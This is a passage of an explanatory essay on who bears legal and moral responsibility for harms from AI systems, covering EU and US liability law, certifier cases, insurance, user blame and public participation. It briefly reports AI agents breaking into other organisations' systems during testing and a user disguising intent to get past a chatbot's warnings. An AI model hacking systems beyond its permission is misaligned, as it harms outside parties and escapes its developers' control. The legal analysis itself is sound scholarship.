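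Kokalari's reply doesn't address part of the complaint, because the AI Act mainly sets duties and fines and gives injured people no general right to compensation. The charger example is a weak argument for a new law, since people physically injured by a defective AI product will soon be able to sue under the revised product rules. Incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during testing are a better argument for reviving the directive. The product rules may not cover a model in testing, because it may not be on the market, and they compensate only individuals, so a company whose network an agent damages would need another legal basis for its claim.

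Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, said in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of the Parliament had pointed to gaps of this kind. One was Axel Voss, himself a member of the centre-right. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, still maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

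### The American preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration also opposes new AI rules, but it presents liability as the alternative. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On 9 October a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but it did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

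Lawsuits have some advantages over regulation. Nobody has to predict every danger in advance, and the company, which knows its product best, can choose its own precautions. But the threat of a lawsuit works only if victims can win. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found that lawyers doubt whether existing law is strong enough. There are few precedents on who pays for damage caused by an autonomous agent or how careful its developer must be, and both the developer and the customer shape what the agent does.

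The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to establish when an agent breaks into a computer without anyone telling it to. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston whom Stanciuc quotes, warned that nobody might be liable under existing law when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for. His warning is convincing for criminal law and statutes that depend on intent, but less so for negligence if a court accepts that a company should have foreseen this kind of behaviour.

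Proposals in Congress would fill the gap in different ways. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, a standard that resembles negligence. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability that would cover users of advanced models as well as their makers.

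The choice between the Hawley-Murphy approach and strict liability affects companies that sell safety tools, even though the bills are mainly about developers. Under the Hawley-Murphy approach, a developer could cite its filters and monitors as evidence that it had set reasonable limits, so it would want tools that impress a jury. Under strict liability, that evidence would not help, and the developer would want tools that reduce the number of injuries because it would pay for each one.

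On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over AI agents. Blycha and colleagues explain that the state accuses the company of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. The case follows several alleged cyberattacks, including one on the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

These allegations are unproven, and plaintiffs bring cases of this kind more to change a company's conduct than to pay one patient's bills. But the court in the California case may issue one of the first rulings on how much care a developer owes outsiders while it is still testing a model. The court may also decide whether a company's public statements about its safety work can be used against it.

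### Certifiers and the people who rely on them

Someone who tests a model and writes a report is selling a service, and the revised EU directive doesn't apply to services as such. A patient would therefore normally have to show that the tester was at fault. Software that tests models is harder to classify. It is a product, and its purpose may be to prevent damage, but it never becomes part of the chatbot. No court has decided whether a patient could sue the software's maker because the software failed to reveal a fault.

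The European litigation over breast implants shows how long it can take to establish what a certifier owes strangers. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold implants around the world for almost two decades, until investigators found in 2010 that it was using cheap industrial silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received the implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). PIP dissolved, so 1,700 women and six distributors sued TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that had certified the implants under EU law.

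The German safety body TÜV argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the breast implants. A French court found it liable in 2013 and ordered it to pay millions of euros. In 2015 an appeals court cleared it (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015), so hundreds of women had to return their compensation. German courts had meanwhile dismissed a patient's claim, and Germany's highest civil court asked the EU Court of Justice what a certifier has to do.

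The EU court ruled in 2017 that certifiers have no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But a certifier that sees evidence of a possible problem must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. Taylor Wessing (2017) noted that the ruling left the conditions of liability to national law, so courts in different countries apply different rules.

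France's highest court applied this test in 2018 and overturned the 2015 ruling. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), it did so because TÜV's subcontractor had said it checked PIP's raw material records, and further investigation might have shown that PIP had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. The case returned to the lower courts, which reached very different decisions in 2021. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) reports that the Paris Court of Appeal dismissed many of the claims before it. The highest court issued four more decisions in May 2023, thirteen years after the implants left the market.

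American courts have held that a firm may be liable for physical harm if it carelessly performs a service that it should recognise as necessary for a third person's safety. The rule applies if the firm's carelessness increased the risk, if the firm had taken over a duty that its client owed to the third person, or if somebody relied on its work. In 1967 a federal court in Delaware refused to dismiss a claim against Underwriters' Laboratories, a testing organisation that had approved a fire extinguisher which later exploded and injured a man. In 1969 a California court ruled on a claim by a woman who had slipped in new shoes advertised with the *Good Housekeeping* seal of approval. It let her sue the magazine's publisher for careless endorsement but refused to treat the publisher like a manufacturer.

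Courts in later cases disagreed about industry bodies. Two patients who caught HIV from blood transfusions each sued the American Association of Blood Banks, which set standards for its members and inspected them. New Jersey's highest court held in 1996 that the association owed such patients a duty of care, but a California appeals court held in 1999 that it did not.

These cases suggest that an AI auditor's liability may depend on what it claims in its report. Suppose the developer had hired a firm to evaluate its model, and the firm had reported that the model was "safe for patients". The hospital would probably have relied on that report, and a court could well decide that the auditor owed the patient a duty of care even though the two had no contract. If the firm had reported only that it ran 500 English prompts about cyberattacks, nobody could reasonably have relied on the report to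 judge how the model would handle a question about chest pain in Portuguese.

An auditor can therefore limit its liability by describing exactly what it tested. This encourages auditors to be honest, but also to promise very little. The PIP rulings limit that strategy, at least in Europe, because an auditor with a narrow assignment still can't ignore a warning sign. If an auditor received the results of only 4,000 test conversations and learned that the developer had run 40,000, it should ask about the rest, much as TÜV should have asked about the gel.

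### Certification as a legal shield

Some American bills would go further and reward certification with protection from lawsuits. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models. As first drafted, it gave developers of certified models a defence against certain claims for personal injury. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025, would instead protect developers who publish information about their models, including known failures, when professionals such as doctors use their systems. The hospital's developer could not have used that protection, because it had disclosed nothing and the patient used the chatbot directly rather than through a doctor.

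Such bills give developers a reason to submit to outside tests before any law requires it, and some certainty about what counts as enough care. But they can also protect developers against claims over faults the tests didn't cover. A certificate based on English conversations could block the Portuguese patient's claim even though nobody had examined the fault that caused the injury. Certifiers would also compete for developers' business, and the easiest certificate to get would offer the same protection as the most demanding one.

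Under a more cautious law, certification would create only a presumption of reasonable care, limited to the risks the certifier examined, and the certifier would remain liable for careless work. The EU directive is less generous to companies. Breaking a mandatory safety rule counts against a manufacturer, but following the rules is a complete defence only if the rules themselves caused the defect.

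### What contracts and insurance can move

Most open-source licences state that the author provides the software "as is" and accepts no liability. This gives the volunteer some protection against the hospital, which accepted the terms when it used the filter, but much less against the patient, who never agreed to them. The EU directive prohibits companies from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person, and American commercial law presumes that such limits are unfair when consumer goods injure someone.

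Contracts are much more powerful between businesses. The developer could require the hospital to indemnify it, which means the hospital promises to reimburse whatever the developer has to pay patients. The patient could still sue the developer, but the hospital would bear the cost. This arrangement is sensible if the hospital is in the best position to prevent the injury. But if the hospital signed only because the developer offered no other terms, the indemnity moves the cost away from the party that knew about the fault. Even customers may have little protection against purely financial losses. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan's terms make the customer bear losses caused by an AI agent, and the new product rules would not change that.

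Insurance spreads the cost over everyone who pays premiums. It can also encourage precautions if, for example, the insurer charges less to a hospital that tests its chatbot in every language it offers. But an insurer needs some idea of how frequent and how large claims will be. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, gave them optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. In Germany, the industry press release *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) urged brokers to check business policies for gaps before the new law applies. Brokers benefit from selling more cover, but the advice seems sound for any firm whose policy was written before software was considered a product.

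Blycha and colleagues worry that strict liability for everyone who deploys an agent would discourage companies from using agents unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. They propose a registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person, so they have a reason to stress the problem, but their point is fair for small deployers. A large hospital group could absorb a €600,000 judgment, while a clinic without insurance might close, and then neither the contract nor the court's ruling would produce any money.

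The EU directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for cases where nobody who is liable can pay. Without such a scheme, the loss falls on the patient and whoever funds the patient's health care and disability benefits.

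## What falls to users and the public

When nobody who is liable can pay, the loss falls on people who did not build the system. Whether they also bear some responsibility depends on whether they are acting as users, affected people or citizens. A user deals with an AI system directly. An affected person lives with the results without having chosen the system, often without knowing that it exists. A citizen helps to decide which systems to allow and on what terms. The same person can have all three roles, but the roles carry quite different duties.

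### What users know and control

A user decides what to type and whether to act on the answer. This gives a lot of control to someone who knowingly invents a false story to get a chatbot past its safeguards, but it gave very little to the patient in the hospital case, who couldn't have known that the model underrated casually described symptoms. Professionals usually have more control than patients. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. It was fair to blame them because looking up cases is part of a lawyer's job.

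AI companies have begun to cite the user's conduct in their defence. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) alleges defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The defendants are OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and up to ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors.

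In November 2025, OpenAI's lawyers replied that if anything caused the death, it was at least partly Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (quoted in Futurism). They pointed to the terms of use, under which users may not ask for advice about self-harm and should not treat output as "a sole source of truth or factual information", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI says he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. His family accuses the company of releasing the model, GPT-4o,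 despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

If Raine did disguise his intentions, that matters, because a company can't respond to a danger it has no means of detecting. The argument from the terms of use is much weaker. Singhal (2026) points out in *The Conscience Fallacy* that an international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, expects designers to anticipate "reasonably foreseeable misuse". With so many users, OpenAI could expect that some would be desperate teenagers whom a ban in the terms would not stop. The hundred referrals show that a safeguard worked repeatedly, but also that OpenAI's system had picked up signs of danger many times and the conversations still went on.

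No ruling has yet been reported on whether misuse excuses OpenAI. The Superior Court of California (2026) listed the Raines' lawsuit among those it considered handling together, and in February it coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). By July there were about two dozen. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that the litigation could last years. Eight state attorneys general filed their own lawsuits against OpenAI in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states coordinated these lawsuits, which share large parts of their text.

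### Whether users have to check

A milder defence is that the user did nothing wrong but should have checked the answer. The Munich regional court rejected this defence on 28 May 2026 in a case against Google (LG München I, 2026). A publishing house and its subsidiary had complained about Google's AI overview, the summary that appears with its search results. When someone typed the publisher's name, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then answered "Yes" and described subscription traps and invoices for phone calls that never took place. It had confused the publishers with other companies, and none of the pages it linked to made that connection.

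Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users could check but held that this did not release Google from liability. German courts already hold newspaper publishers liable for a complete statement on the front page, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The overview also made a complete statement, and nothing in it suggested that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to read all the links.

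The order is an interim injunction that makes Google stop repeating the claims. It doesn't award damages and did not require proof of fault. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). On 1 June, another regional court, LG Berlin II (2026), rejected a perfume company's trademark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated content about imitations of its scents. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that, in the Berlin court's view, users understand such summaries as drawn from other people's websites. The two cases fall under different laws, so both outcomes could stand, but the courts clearly made different assumptions about users. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) expects Germany's Federal Court of Justice to hear a similar case from Hamm, which may settle the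 question.

The Munich court's view is more convincing, mainly because a user's failure to check can hurt someone else. If a user believes a false story about a publisher, the publisher loses the sale, and it can't make strangers check. Checking is also hard. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) cites tests that found mistakes in Google's overviews about 10 per cent of the time, but someone who knows that figure still doesn't know which answers to doubt. The hospital's patient could have checked the chatbot's advice only by calling a doctor, and the chatbot was there to tell patients whether they needed one.

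Schneier also worries that if companies were liable for their employees' mistakes but not for their software's, they would have an incentive to replace careful people with error-prone software.

### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes the person who is supposed to check is an employee, who can become a "moral crumple zone", a term the anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, as Singhal summarises the idea, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation to the operator's detriment.

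One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a command to close a valve, whether or not the valve had actually closed. The valve had stayed open, and much of the early blame fell on the operators who had trusted the light.

The hospital could easily create a moral crumple zone while trying to improve its service. Suppose it assigns one nurse, who doesn't read Portuguese, to review 400 chatbot answers in an eight-hour shift, or one every 72 seconds. When a dangerous answer gets through, the records will show that the nurse approved it. But the nurse would deserve blame only if they had enough time and information to spot the mistake and the authority to stop the answer. Otherwise, whoever designed the job is responsible.

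Experiments suggest that people tend to blame the nearest human. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about imagined crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient about faulty automation.

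In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, mock jurors who could no longer blame the AI system often blamed the victim or the user instead. Both experiments used imagined cases, and real jurors would hear from lawyers and expert witnesses. Still, a company might benefit from describing its product as an independent agent, because people who first blame the product may never go on to blame the company.

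Singhal describes the reverse of Elish's crumple zone, with the machine taking the blame instead of a person. If everyone says that a model "went rogue", nobody asks who chose its training data or connected it to the tools it misused.

### People who never chose the system

People affected by an AI tool usually have even less control over it than its users do. The woman suing OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Whether or not OpenAI is right, arguments that users are responsible for misusing a tool or failing to check its output cannot apply to the people he shot.

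Hopkins and colleagues sort what injured people might want into recourse, repair, reparation and prevention. The table applies these categories to their hypothetical sepsis case, in which an update to transcription software corrupts the records that another company's model relies on.

| Remedy | Meaning | What a sepsis patient needs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recourse | Somebody stops the harm | The hospital stops using the faulty software | The patient doesn't know that the software is involved |
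| Repair | Somebody corrects the harm and restores what was there before | Accurate records and proper treatment | The transcription company may not know that it caused a problem, and the damage to the patient may be permanent |
| Reparation | Somebody compensates for the harm | Money for treatment and lost income | The patient has to trace the injury to a particular product |
| Prevention | Somebody removes the danger in advance | Tests of how each update affects other companies' products | The companies may not know of each other |

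A remedy has to be possible, and those who would provide it have to agree or be forced to. The chance of getting one depends partly on the market. If one firm owns the whole chain, it can trace a fault by comparing versions of its software, but it has little reason to admit the fault, and the hospital may be unable to drop one product from a bundle. If many small firms compete, the hospital can quickly switch to another sepsis model, but the new model may rely on the same faulty transcriptions, and finding the cause may be impossible. In every market, the hospital can threaten to take its business elsewhere, which a patient usually can't. Hopkins and colleagues reason from a hypothetical case and did not interview patients or companies, so their analysis can't show how often each obstacle occurs.

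The Munich case gives some evidence of how hard recourse can be. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google answered the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They submitted the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The publishers also couldn't sue the websites the overview drew on, because those sites had never made the false claims. LG München I saw this as a further reason to hold Google directly responsible, since a victim might otherwise have nobody to sue unless the falsehood was obvious.

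Affected people have hardly any duties in such cases beyond reporting a problem they notice. A company that wants those reports should provide one address that works and accept complaints from people who aren't its customers.

### What citizens owe

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young's work explains why a citizen who has never heard of the hospital's chatbot, and did nothing to the patient, may still have a duty to act. Under what she called the liability model, responsibility falls on whoever caused a harm, which tends to clear everyone else. Young wanted to supplement it with a "social connection model" for injustices that arise from many people's ordinary behaviour. Her main example was sweatshop clothing. Shoppers, retailers and manufacturers mostly follow accepted rules, but together they sustain an industry that treats its workers badly. Young thought that everyone who takes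 part in such a process shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, which they can meet only by acting with others, but that they don't deserve blame for its past results.

Suppose medical chatbots across the country serve Portuguese speakers badly because there is less Portuguese text to train on, few people write tests in Portuguese, and hospitals buy whatever is cheapest. A lawsuit against one hospital would leave most of this unchanged. Under Young's model, taxpayers, patients and programmers have a reason to press for changes such as a rule that public hospitals must test a chatbot in every language they offer it in.

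Critics object that this gives people more duties than they can fulfil. Anyone who buys clothes, has a bank account and uses a chatbot is connected to hundreds of injustices, and may have time to work on one of them. Large companies could also avoid their own responsibility by saying that everybody is responsible. Young answered that people's duties differ according to their power over the process, the privileges they gain from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to organise. A developer has far more power than a shopkeeper who uses its chatbot, and a patients' association can organise as a single patient can't.

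These considerations help a person choose where to start, but they don't settle how much is enough. They also imply, awkwardly, that victims share the responsibility, since victims have the greatest interest in change. Portuguese-speaking patients know best what goes wrong, but it would be fairer to pay them for their advice than to tell them they have a duty to give it.

In her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to separating this responsibility so sharply from blame. She argued that people who have a duty to act and keep failing to do so eventually deserve blame. She seems right, at least about those with real power. A health minister who ignores years of complaints about medical chatbots is much more to blame than a voter who never heard of them.

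### Who decides which risks are acceptable

Surveys suggest that people want public authorities to control AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, published a survey of 3,513 UK residents in March 2025. Of those surveyed, 88 per cent thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm, and 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. These answers concern who should prevent harm, not who should pay for it afterwards. Favouring regulation is also easy when a survey doesn't mention its costs.

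Singhal argues that developers currently decide for themselves which risks are acceptable. The leading developers publish safety frameworks, in which they set capability thresholds for their models and promise certain safeguards once a model crosses one. Singhal's "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because its most visible component, the model, has been given a conscience. That conscience comes from the people who wrote the training data, ranked the model's answers and drafted its guiding principles, while other people set the thresholds for safeguards. A model that "goes rogue" has therefore exceeded a limit that people set, in a situation they didn't foresee.

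The argument depends on a distinction between safety and security. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, safety means freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and society's current values determine what is tolerable. Security means enforcing a policy, which the system's owner can write. Singhal thinks the frameworks mostly provide security by these definitions. Meta, for instance, promises to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta itself decides what is acceptable. Such a framework may still reduce risk, and Singhal leaves open how well the frameworks work.

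Singhal considers the objection that it is reasonable to start from what a model can do, because developers using the frameworks already assess the risks of deployment and the harm that remains after safeguards, and assign responsibility within the company. Singhal accepts capabilities as a starting point, but replies that the developer still chooses the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient.

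This reply is convincing about who makes the decision, but Singhal overstates how free the developers are. Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for the most capable models, and under the new European product liability rules, courts will judge products by the safety the public is entitled to expect. Companies also can't simply look up "society's values", because people disagree about how much risk to accept for a new medicine and will surely disagree about AI. A threshold written by the developer is better than none until some public body is ready to decide.

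Singhal goes too far in proposing that a developer that keeps its training methods secret should have to prove that each reported harm was not caused by its model. Even an innocent company would often be unable to prove this, and anyone could file a report. Singhal's suggestion that incident reports should state who made the relevant decisions, as well as what the model did, is much easier to adopt.

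### How the public could take part

For a tool like the volunteer's filter, the public can take part fairly simply. In an invented example, 50 of every 10,000 patient messages describe an emergency, and the filter has two settings.

| Setting | Messages sent to a nurse | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1,000 | 2 |
| Relaxed | 200 | 10 |

The cautious setting catches eight more emergencies but requires 800 more reviews, or 100 for each extra emergency caught. An engineer can measure these numbers but has no special authority to decide whether the extra safety is worth the nurses' time. A panel of patients and nurses could discuss that in an afternoon, as long as it included people who speak the languages in which the filter works worst. The panel would also need some power, because many ethics toolkits already tell engineers to consult outsiders, whom the company can then ignore.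 The hospital could promise either to follow the panel's choice or to publish its reasons for rejecting it.

Involving the public in setting thresholds for the most powerful models is harder. Singhal suggests "hybrid forums", in which experts and non-experts deliberate together. Universities, industry and government would all take part so that no single organisation controls the outcome. Experts could estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a biological weapon, and non-experts could help decide how much of that risk to accept in return for the model's benefits. But the estimates will often be very uncertain, and companies and governments will want to keep some of the evidence secret. A national forum would also leave out people in other countries, even though a model released in California can harm someone in Lisbon.

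At least one AI developer has seriously tried involving the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. Anthropic later added a principle from this exercise, on respect for disability rights, to those it used for its Claude 3 models. So ordinary people can write usable rules for a model, but Anthropic still chose which rules to adopt.

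The volunteer can't organise anything on that scale, but can make the filter's setting adjustable and publish how many emergencies the filter misses at each setting in every language tested. A hospital and its patients can then choose one themselves.
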